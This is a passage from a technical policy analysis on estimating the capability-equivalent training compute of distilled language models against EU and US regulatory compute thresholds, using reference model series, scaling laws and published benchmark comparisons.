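These prices are optimistic. Reflection AI got only 21 percent of the top speed out of its chips while pre-training Beam, and at that rate the prices would more than double. They also exclude salaries, data and failed runs.

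A series for the EU threshold has to include larger runs. If a regulator copied Delphi's design but made every run 100 times larger, the small runs would go up to 3 × 10^22 FLOP and cost at most $2.4 million in total. Delphi's seven test runs would become three at 10^23 FLOP, three at 10^24 and one at 10^25, and would cost $13.3 million, so checking the curve would cost several times as much as fitting it. The whole series would cost up to $15.7 million. Scaling it up to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would raise that to as much as about $157 million.

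Universities and non-profit institutes can run the smaller kind of series, as the Allen Institute for AI and the Marin Community have done. A government could pay for the European version, and could save most of the money by leaving out the largest test run and accepting a less certain estimate. A small developer could not reasonably run either, because the hypothetical student cost $1.2 million to train and a series to measure it properly would cost about thirteen times that.

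The large AI companies could easily train such a series, and many already have one. But their recipes are secret, and a company has an interest in the result when the student model is its own. It would probably be best for a regulator to commission a single series and publish it, including the weights. That series could be used to assess every student model until its recipe became outdated, and developers could check their own models against it before release.

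### Access to the student

The procedure doesn't require information about the teacher, the training data or the student's size, but a rule that uses the larger of C_eq and actual compute still requires the developer's own count of actual compute.

To estimate equivalent compute from loss, the tester needs the probability that the student assigns to each token in a chosen text, given the tokens before it. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from a model with downloadable weights. For a closed model, the developer has to supply the probabilities or let the tester run the model on the developer's machines. The tester then expresses the loss per byte, as Reflection AI does, so that different tokenizers do not distort the comparison.

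The text also has to be new to the student. Reflection AI removed material that overlapped with its test sets from its own training data, but a regulator cannot filter another developer's training data, so it would need unpublished text or text written after the student's training ended. Once a closed model has processed the text on its developer's machines, the developer may have a copy. The safest course is therefore to use fresh text each time and measure the stored reference models on it again, which takes little compute compared with training them.

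If the tester scores the reference models on a multiple-choice test by the probability they give each listed answer, the estimate requires those probabilities from the student too. Tests with written answers require much less access. The hinted method requires extra access only to the reference models, which the regulator owns, while the student takes the ordinary test. A regulator could therefore apply the method to a closed model through the interface that customers use, provided that the developer gives the regulator and customers the same model with the same settings.

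## Estimating equivalent compute from models that already exist

A regulator that cannot pay for a reference series can use models that other people have already trained. Developers have released hundreds of models with downloadable weights, often with their sizes and token counts, and public leaderboards list their scores on the same tests. The regulator then only has to run the student on those tests, which costs far less than training a model. However, the regulator has no control over how these models were trained and depends on what developers disclose about their training.

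### From scores to FLOP

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked out how to estimate equivalent compute from existing models. They gathered benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The eight benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

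They then reduced the eight scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models (the first component), then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97 percent.

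Within a family, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit):

S = w × log₁₀ C + b

Here w is the gain in score from ten times as much compute, and b sets the height of the line. Both vary between families because some recipes turn compute into ability more efficiently. If the student scores s, solving for C gives

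log₁₀ C_eq = (s − b) / w

Ruan and colleagues call this figure the model's "f-equivalent FLOPs", where f is the reference family. They chose Llama 2 for f, so the figure is capability-equivalent compute with Llama 2 as the reference recipe. To compare models on a particular task, they replace the first component with the combination of components that best predicts scores on that task, and fit the line to that combination.

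Evaluators need to know the training compute of only the reference family. They can place a closed model like GPT-4 on the Llama 2 line from its scores, even though its developer never published its training compute.

The method has done well in forecasting tests. When fitted to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, it predicted how 30 larger models would do on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly with scale. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from those of weaker models. These tests show that some scores predict others, but not that Meta could have matched a given student by training another Llama 2 model with the equivalent compute, which is what C_eq implies. Ruan and colleagues caution that their laws do not carry over directly to pre-training.

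A developer may also have used more compute to train a published model family than its scores required. Meta trained all three Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 29 for the largest. A series with a better ratio of tokens to parameters might have reached the smallest model's score with less compute.

### Phi-2 in two currencies

Phi-2 is a good test case because Microsoft trained it partly on text generated by other models. The table gives percentage scores for Phi-2 and two reference families, from Ruan and colleagues' published data. The last column is the unweighted average of seven of their tests, a simple substitute for the first component. XWinograd tests understanding in several languages, and HumanEval tests programming.

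| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | XWinograd | HumanEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43.8 | 75.5 | 12.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 29.9 | 66.5 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7.2 × 10^21 | 39.4 | 57.6 | 11.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | 46.7 | 64.4 | 18.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 5.8 × 10^22 | 56.5 | 68.9 | 26.2 | 55.0 |
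| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 62.0 | 75.2 | 34.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 3.4 × 10^23 | 69.4 | 77.8 | 39.6 | 64.3 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 7.7 × 10^23 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 42.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 45.1 | 71.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 2.3 × 10^22 | 57.9 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The line through the two Llama 2 models has w = 12.80 and b = −239.7. Phi-2's average, to two decimals, is 59.09, so

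log₁₀ C_eq = (59.09 + 239.7) / 12.80 = 23.34

or about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The best line through the seven Qwen1.5 models has w = 13.94 and b = −263.9, which gives 23.17, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same student therefore has an equivalence ratio of nearly 10 in Llama 2 FLOP and 6.5 in Qwen1.5 FLOP. Neither is wrong. Qwen1.5 gets more out of its compute on these tests, so it needs less of it to match Phi-2.

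The disagreement is fairly small, partly because differences between the families happen to cancel out in the average. On MMLU alone, the two figures are about 2.9 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^22, more than a factor of three apart. An older family can give a much higher estimate. BLOOM, a multilingual series from 2022, has five models in the same data, and a line through all five puts Phi-2 at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using only the two largest gives 2.3 × 10^25, which would put Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, above the EU threshold. No BLOOM model scores as high as Phi-2, so both figures are extrapolations, and a regulator should probably reject any C_eq above the training compute of the largest model in the reference family.

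Phi-2's abilities are also unusually uneven, which its average of 59 doesn't show. It beats Qwen1.5 72B at programming with less than a fiftieth of the compute, but does worse than the smallest Qwen1.5 model on XWinograd.

### Skills in place of a single score

Researchers disagree about what the first component measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size, because size strongly affects scores, and that the method treats benchmark errors as ability. The first objection matters less for C_eq, which is meant to place models on a scale of compute, but it matters more for distilled students, whose abilities do not follow size in the usual way. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences a few abilities and those abilities influence scores, with an allowance for error in each test. This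 model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a model based on components.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, also work with several skills. Their fit to 12 benchmarks suggested three, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Each skill depends on a model's parameters N and training tokens D separately:

skill = a + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N)(log D)

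Each skill has its own β values, which are the same for every family. Only a, the family's efficiency at that skill, varies. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended on both size and data.

Many pairs of N and D reach the same skill level, so C_eq is the smallest 6ND at which the reference family would match the student. This is closer to the definition than fitting a line through the sizes a developer released, but the search must stay within the range of existing models. At 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the best run for instruction following had 72 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which uses the whole budget and is at the top of that range. The formula therefore can't give a reliable estimate at 10^25 FLOP.

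Because the slopes are shared across families, one model is enough to locate a new family. Ruan and colleagues need several because they fit a separate slope for each family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) goes further by treating each family's efficiency as a random draw from a common distribution, which gives a range for each prediction. A regulator could then also use a typical family as the reference, instead of having to justify choosing Llama 2 over Qwen. However, a typical family of 2026 may well have been distilled from a teacher model itself.

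### A capability score for the AI Act

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose using the first component to decide which models match the most advanced ones, the standard in Article 51. They argue that scores are potentially more robust than a compute count because scores reflect factors such as the quality of the training data.

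They look for benchmarks that are widely accepted, that test general abilities or add one that the others miss, and that are public if developers will test their own models. They would drop a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within 1 percentage point of its ceiling. A benchmark probably takes too much money or labor if a run costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person over three days. They suggest a basket of MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, HumanEval, and subsets of two tests in which models act as software or machine-learning engineers. They recommend revising the basket and the cut-off every six months.

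As a demonstration, they ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale and extracted the first component, which accounted for 69 percent of the variation. A new model's position on this component is the weighted sum of its four scores, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the hardest MATH questions and 1.98 for HumanEval.

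The regulator sets the cut-off by naming a model it considers borderline. The study uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, but adds that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83 and would be above the cut-off, although its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens imply only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used more than ten times as much compute but scores 0.52 and would be below the cut-off. A compute threshold set between the two models would classify both the opposite way.

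To save money, the regulator would test each model in stages and stop if it scored badly. As an illustration, the first stage requires 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. This rule would work badly for distilled students, because MMLU-Pro mostly tests stored knowledge, where small students tend to be weakest. The Gemma student discussed earlier scored only 43.6 percent, so the regulator would stop testing it before measuring its much stronger mathematics.

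Hobbhahn and colleagues report that the ranking is stable, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Tau stayed at 0.91 or higher when they removed any one benchmark, and averaged 0.81 when they recalculated the component from only 3 of the 33 models. A stable ranking is enough to judge whether a model is above GPT-4o, but C_eq also depends on the distances between models, which could change a lot without altering the order.

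The paper presents its data only as a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters is listed at 73 percent on the hardest level of MATH, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, which cannot be right. The paper also acknowledges that nobody fully understands what the component means, that its generality depends on the basket of benchmarks, and that the set of models behind it keeps changing. Any policy should therefore leave room to replace the method.

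The study scores 33 models relative to one another but doesn't convert the scores to FLOP. Three of the models can be used to estimate the conversion. Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters took about 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored −1.80, −0.02 and 0.52. A line fitted to all three puts GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, at about 6 × 10^25 Llama-equivalent FLOP. But the smallest model's 10.6 percent on GPQA Diamond is far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so its data look faulty. Leaving that model out triples the estimate to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Stopping at the score was probably sensible for the Commission's purpose.

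### Undisclosed compute and missing neighbours

Errors in the compute figures used for a reference line carry over to the C_eq values estimated from it. If the true figures for a reference family are all three times the published ones, every student's C_eq should be three times higher too.

Many developers no longer publish such figures. When a developer discloses neither the chips it used nor the model's design, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, according to *Estimation*, a guide to its database. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads the unknown model's compute off the curves. For leading models of 2024, it used only reference models that were about as efficient as Llama 3 or better.

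Some training compute figures in Epoch AI's database are inferred from benchmark scores, so they are estimates of C_eq. For a distilled student, such a figure could be mistaken for the compute the developer actually used. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to analyze how scores relate to compute. A reference set that included them would be partly circular, because they already assume such a relationship. The database also grades its entries by confidence, with 90 percent ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. A "speculative" entry of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which is too uncertain to serve as a reference point for a threshold at 10^25.

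There are also few models near the thresholds. The largest model in Ruan and colleagues' original data, Llama 3 70B, used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. These counts include only models whose compute somebody can estimate. The 30 models would be spread across many developers, but fitting a line requires at least two models from the same family, preferably one on either side of the student.

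Some tests are also uninformative over much of the range of training compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that most models below 10^24 FLOP do little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, and that above that level scores rise about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A more serious problem is that recent models such as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 score higher than older ones with similar compute.

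### When the reference models had teachers too

If the reference models also learned from teachers, they are no longer a from-scratch baseline. Suppose that every reference model performs as well as a from-scratch model trained with five times its compute. Without any change to the hypothetical student from the beginning, its estimated C_eq would fall from 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 3.6 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, and its ratio would fall from 15 to 3.

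Usually the teaching is uneven, because developers distil the small models in a family from a large one, as Google did with Gemma 2. An invented family shows the effect:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score if trained from scratch | Score with small models distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 40 | 50 |
| 10^24 | 55 | 60 |
| 10^25 | 70 | 70 |

The distilled family has a flatter line, which gives a C_eq of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for a student that scores 55, when the true figure is 10^24. For a student that scores 75, above every model in the family, the line gives 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure is 2.2 × 10^25. So contamination normally makes C_eq too low within the range of the reference models and can make it too high beyond that range.

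Ruan and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2024, when the Phi models stood out as far more efficient than the rest. They suspected that the training compute figure left out the compute used to generate Phi's synthetic text. Removing one unusual family out of 21 is easy, but it is much harder to clean a reference set in which most recent models have trained on other models' output. Developers sometimes don't know that their models have done so, because such text is now widespread on the web.

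Larger data sets don't solve this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2 percent exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH and 42 percent on GPQA. Reading the curve backwards, from score to compute, gives roughly the least compute any developer has needed for a score, as the definition of C_eq requires. But the top models are likely to include those with the best teachers, and the compute count covers only the base model's pre-training, so fine-tuning on a teacher's answers adds nothing to it. A distilled student on that curve would have an equivalence ratio of about 1.

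Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. It remained accurate on four of six benchmarks, with the proportion of models below the curve within 2 percentage points of the target. The clear exception was mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated top score on the hardest level of MATH rose from 3 to 94 percent between the earliest and latest models in the data, compared with 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Better training methods surely explain part of this, but mathematics is also where worked solutions from a teacher help most. A reference set of public models therefore becomes outdated fastest on the skills that student models learn most easily. Zhang and colleagues also found that only the first component rose clearly with compute, which is a reason to distrust compute equivalents based on the other components.

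A regulator could freeze the reference set at a date before distillation became common. Llama 2 is a reasonable candidate, but its largest model used less than a tenth of the EU threshold, and its training recipe dates from 2023. Alternatively, the regulator could accept a reference set that includes distilled models and treat C_eq as a minimum for any student within the set's range. If that minimum is above the threshold, the developer has little ground to object that the reference models were distilled. A minimum below the threshold would leave open whether the student's true equivalent compute is above it, and many of the students that matter would probably get this result.

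Combining the two methods is more promising. If Maia Polo and colleagues are right that model families differ mainly in efficiency, a regulator could train one model from scratch with a published recipe to set the height of the reference line, and take the slope from public models. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1 million, compared with $15.7 million for a full European series. The slope would still come from families that include distilled models, so the regulator would want a second, smaller run to check it.

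## What the measure gives for distilled models

Published results do not support using a single ratio to convert a distilled model's compute into from-scratch compute. When capability is measured by loss, a teacher might double or triple a small student's equivalent compute, and the benefit shrinks as the student trains for longer. On contest mathematics, the equivalence ratio can exceed 20. Most studies also compare the student with something other than a model trained from scratch, so their headline savings are hard to use in a rule.

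### Distillation during pre-training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In the distillation runs, the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In the baseline runs, models of the same design learned from the text itself. The text was C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, too early to contain much writing by language models. The baselines were therefore truly trained from scratch, which is rare in this literature.

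They fitted one formula to 73 ordinary training runs:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

This is the usual scaling law with one extra exponent. The constants are E = 1.220, A = 3,355, B = 18,186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. They fitted a second formula to 697 distillation runs:

L_S = L_T + g × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's, so the rest of the formula is the gap between them. The gap shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more text. The constants here are A′ = 2,243, B′ = 24,181, α′ = 0.321, β′ = 0.637 and γ′ = 0.764. The factor g depends on how good a learner the student is compared with its teacher:

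g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁L))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The constants are c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315 and f₁ = 0.090. Both formulas match the measured losses to within about 1 percent.

The teacher's size and training data do not appear in the second formula, because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Past a certain point, a teacher with a lower loss produces a worse student, probably because it has learned patterns that the student is too small to represent. The teacher's training compute is therefore a poor guide to how much a student gained from the teacher.

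Take a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Its teacher has 7.75 billion parameters, trained on 155 billion tokens. The first formula gives the teacher a loss of 2.004, and would give the student 2.375 if it learned from text alone. With the teacher, the student reaches

L_S = 2.004 + 0.121 × 2.257 = 2.277

An ordinary model with the best ratio of data to size needs about 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP to reach this loss. The student's own training took 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so its equivalence ratio is 2.5. The table shows the same calculation for longer training with the same teacher.

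| Student's training tokens | Loss without teacher | Loss with teacher | Ratio without teacher | Ratio with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.375 | 2.277 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 billion | 2.240 | 2.205 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| 500 billion | 2.163 | 2.152 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

At 500 billion tokens, the student has trained far past the best ratio of data to model size. This lowers its equivalence ratio to well below 1, and the teacher barely changes that. According to the formulas, the student's losses with and without the teacher become equal at roughly 2 trillion tokens, well beyond the range of the experiments. After that, the student would do better without this teacher.

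Busbridge and colleagues find that this pattern holds generally. Ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough compute or data, though larger students need more of either before it does. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Even then, producing the teacher's outputs can take more compute than distillation saves. In the example, computing probabilities for 20 billion tokens takes 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, slightly more than the equivalent training run from scratch.

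They also report that a 500-million-parameter student needs about three-quarters of the compute of an ordinary model of its size to reach a loss of 2.4, and that a 10-billion-parameter student needs about half to reach 2.2. The ordinary models therefore need about 1.3 and 2 times as much compute as the students. These figures probably assume that the teacher already exists. According to the text, they include the teacher's training, but that contradicts the paper's finding that distillation never saves compute when that training is counted. The ratios also aren't quite equivalence ratios, because they compare models of the same size, while C_eq lets the from-scratch model take whatever size is best.

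### A ceiling on loss

Ordinary training catches up because a teacher changes what the student learns from but not what a model of that size can represent. However good the teacher, the student's loss should not fall below the level that unlimited text would give it. This puts a ceiling on any C_eq measured by loss. In a well-proportioned from-scratch model, the loss from limited data is α/β times the loss from limited size. To match a student that has no loss from limited data, the from-scratch model therefore has to be larger by a factor of

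(1 + α/β)^(1/α)

The factor is 5.1 with the constants above and 6.8 with the corrected Chinchilla constants.

The hypothetical 20-billion-parameter student from the beginning could therefore match at most a from-scratch model with about 137 billion parameters, which takes 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train under the Chinchilla recipe. Its equivalence ratio could not exceed 1.7 on loss, although it was 15 on a broad set of tests. Under the same recipe, a student would need at least 46 billion parameters to reach an equivalent compute of 10^25 FLOP on loss, whatever its teacher. A better architecture or better training text than the reference recipe's could raise these limits, but a better teacher alone could not. A threshold based on loss would therefore miss most of the small, capable students that an equivalence test is meant to catch.

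Busbridge and colleagues could say little about skills, because most of their models scored close to chance on school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU).

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

For reasoning, the usual comparison is between a student that learns from a teacher's worked solutions and a model trained by reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made this comparison with two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. The student copy made two or three passes over 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had prepared with its R1 model. The other copy trained for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The student scored 72.6 percent on the AIME mathematics contest, and the other copy scored 47.0 percent. The gap was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where they scored 62.1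 and 55.0 percent.

Both models started from the same base model, whose pre-training took far more compute than anything DeepSeek did afterwards. Its training data may also have included text from other reasoning models. DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on an older base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model came out. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

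The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) comes closer to a measured exchange rate. Alibaba's researchers improved the same 8-billion-parameter model in two separate ways. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised its AIME score from 55.0 to 67.6. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, took 1,800 GPU hours and raised the score to 74.4. Distillation scored higher with about a tenth of the GPU hours, so the compute saving at this stage was more than tenfold. But the starting model had already learned from a teacher's answers, so the baseline was itself distilled.

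Reinforcement learning also did not change the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which stayed at 90.0 percent, while distillation raised it to 93.3 percent. This difference of about one problem in thirty is only slight evidence, but it suggests that the teacher added some ability and that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable.

Results from 2026 are less favourable to distillation. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning over the same number of updates, at similar compute per update. Distillation improved the students quickly and then stalled, while reinforcement learning improved them slowly and for longer. By the end, reinforcement learning was ahead for two of the three students and level for the third. The equivalence ratio for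 this stage could therefore be well above 1 early in training and below 1 at the end. A combined method beat both. It uses the teacher's probabilities to decide which tokens of a successful answer deserve most credit.

Wang and colleagues also found that the teacher's accuracy does not determine how much the student learns. Two teachers averaged 59.0 and 58.9 percent on ten mathematics tests, but the second wrote shorter solutions, and its student averaged 56.9 percent, compared with 59.0 for the first teacher's student. In pre-training, the teacher's loss had been enough to predict the student's result.

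The quality of the reinforcement learning matters too. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that DeepSeek used. On three mathematics tests, a model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4 percent, while two models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 85.1 and 93.6 percent. Whether distillation does better therefore depends on which of those two is the baseline. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a new form of distillation outperformed reinforcement learning, raising a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 10 percent on AIME to above 41 percent in 150 updates. Reinforcement learning had reached only 35 percent after 240 updates.

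| Model | Test | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Amount of training | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 2–3 passes over 800,000 samples; over 10,000 steps | Pre-trained base |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 1,800 and 17,920 GPU hours | Already distilled |
| Qwen3-4B | Ten mathematics tests | 56.0 | 57.4 | 160 updates each | Finished model |
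| Qwen3-1.7B | Ten mathematics tests | 44.8 | 44.8 | 160 updates each | Finished model |
| R1's 1.5B student | Ten mathematics tests | 35.3 | 36.9 | 160 updates each | Already distilled |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Three mathematics tests | 91.4 | 85.1 or 93.6 | Not matched | Pre-trained base |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | Above 41 | 35 | 150 and 240 updates | Existing model |

None of these baselines starts from scratch, and the ratio depends heavily on the starting point. If the GPUs in the Qwen3 comparison were H100s running at half their top speed, reinforcement learning took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP and distillation about 3.2 × 10^21. Pre-training the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a tenfold saving in the last stage reduces total training compute by only about 4 percent.

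The equivalence ratio for the whole model can still be high, because a developer without a teacher might need a much larger base model to match the student. The comparisons above hold the base model fixed, so they cannot measure this.

### The case for a tenfold adjustment

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would avoid case-by-case estimates by lowering the compute threshold about tenfold for models built by reusing another model. The EU threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP. In the United States, the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, would have fallen to 10^25. As an alternative, they suggest covering every model whose teacher exceeds the threshold. This would also stop developers from escaping the rules by training a large teacher, never releasing it, and selling only a small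 student.

The factor of ten comes from several experiments that measured different things.

| Example | What the figure compares | Factor | Equal performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | Size of teacher and student | 7.5 | Not required |
| DistilBERT | Size of teacher and student | 1.7 | Not required |
| Orca | Training compute of ChatGPT and the student | About 10 | Roughly |
| MiniMA | Training compute | 50 | Not stated |
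| MiniLLM | Compute of ordinary and distilled models | 2.5 | Yes |
| Kickstarted agents | Training steps from scratch and with teachers | 9.6 | Yes |
| Reincarnated agents | Compute from scratch and with an earlier agent | 10–15 to match it, 2–5 to surpass it | Yes |

Pistillo and Villalobos reason that if a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher, its developer can use up to ten times less compute. That holds only if student and teacher train on the same amount of text. A student with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text takes as much compute to train as its teacher. The saving can also be larger than the difference in size implies. DistilBERT has 40 percent fewer parameters than its teacher, which implies a 1.7-fold saving, but Epoch AI puts its training compute at only 3 percent of the teacher's, a saving of about 33-fold.

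A student that is smaller than its teacher is usually weaker too. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance, so it should be compared with a model trained from scratch to that level. Such a model would probably have needed less compute than the teacher, so 33 is not DistilBERT's equivalence ratio.

Compute falls by less than the number of steps, because the teacher has to run at every step. By the usual counts for language models, an ordinary training step takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and a teacher of the student's size adds 2. A 9.6-fold saving in steps then becomes a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or only 2.2-fold if the teacher is ten times larger than the student. The saving in compute is the full 9.6-fold only if the rule does not count the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs. The kickstarting and reincarnation results also come from reinforcement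 learning agents, not from language models pre-trained on text.

MiniLLM is the best evidence in the table for a language model's equivalence ratio, because it compares the compute of distilled and ordinary models at equal performance. The best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than the ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5. Orca supports a factor nearer ten. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings, and they call for better estimates.

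Even a well-measured average would misclassify many models. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, uses 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would exceed the lowered EU threshold. Measured by loss, its C_eq could not exceed about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP under the Chinchilla recipe, whatever its teacher. R1's 7-billion-parameter student would probably fall below the lowered threshold, although it scores 55.5 on AIME, compared with 47.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning.

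The rule also needs a definition of reuse. If any training on another model's output counted as reuse, the lower threshold would apply to nearly every new model, and the EU would in effect have a general threshold of 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos considered that manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above that level by the end of 2024, but the number has surely grown since.

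A tenfold reduction would work better as a trigger for measurement. A developer whose distilled model exceeds 10^24 FLOP would have to submit it for an estimate of C_eq, and the full duties would apply only if the estimate exceeded 10^25. An error in the multiplier would then usually lead to some testing rather than years of unnecessary duties. Very small student models with exceptional skills would still fall below the trigger, so the regulator would need the power to require estimates for other models.

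### One student on two benchmarks

The 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 is a good candidate for a worked estimate because DeepSeek published its base model, training method and scores. It scored 69.7 percent on AIME and 59.1 percent on GPQA Diamond.

The first assumption is that Alibaba pre-trained the student's base model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 18 trillion tokens, the figure it gives for the Qwen2.5 family. Pre-training would then have taken 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning on R1's samples added less than half a percent, even if every sample had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens.

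The reference recipe is Qwen pre-training followed by DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained this way used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. Each reinforcement learning step used 512 answers of at most 32,768 tokens, so 10,000 steps added no more than about 2 percent to that compute. The student scores higher than this model on both tests. If more compute never makes the recipe worse, the equivalence ratio is at least 3.5 / 1.5, or about 2.3.

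A point estimate also needs the rate at which scores rise with compute. For GPQA Diamond, Denain's rate of 12 points for each tenfold increase is available, although it comes from a mixture of models and not from this recipe. The student is 4.1 points ahead, so

C_eq = 3.5 × 10^24 × 10^(4.1/12) ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

and the ratio is about 5.

For AIME, the rate has to come from DeepSeek's two teacherless runs on Qwen models. The older 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.3 percent. If its pre-training covered 7 trillion tokens, Alibaba's figure for that generation, it used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, leaving out its extra training on mathematics. Scores then rise by about 23 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The student is 22.7 points ahead of the larger model, so

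C_eq = 3.5 × 10^24 × 10^(22.7/23) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

and the ratio is more than 20. Judged by AIME, this student is more than three times above the EU threshold, but judged by GPQA Diamond it is below it.

The AIME figure is much weaker than the other. It extrapolates almost tenfold from a line through two points, and the two base models differ in more than compute. R1-Zero, a larger DeepSeek model that also learned to reason without a teacher, provides a check. Epoch AI reports that it reached 71 percent on AIME and that its reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to about 4.0 × 10^24. A regulator that used DeepSeek's architecture as the reference would therefore get a ratio of about 2.7 instead of more than 20.

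### When no reference model is good enough

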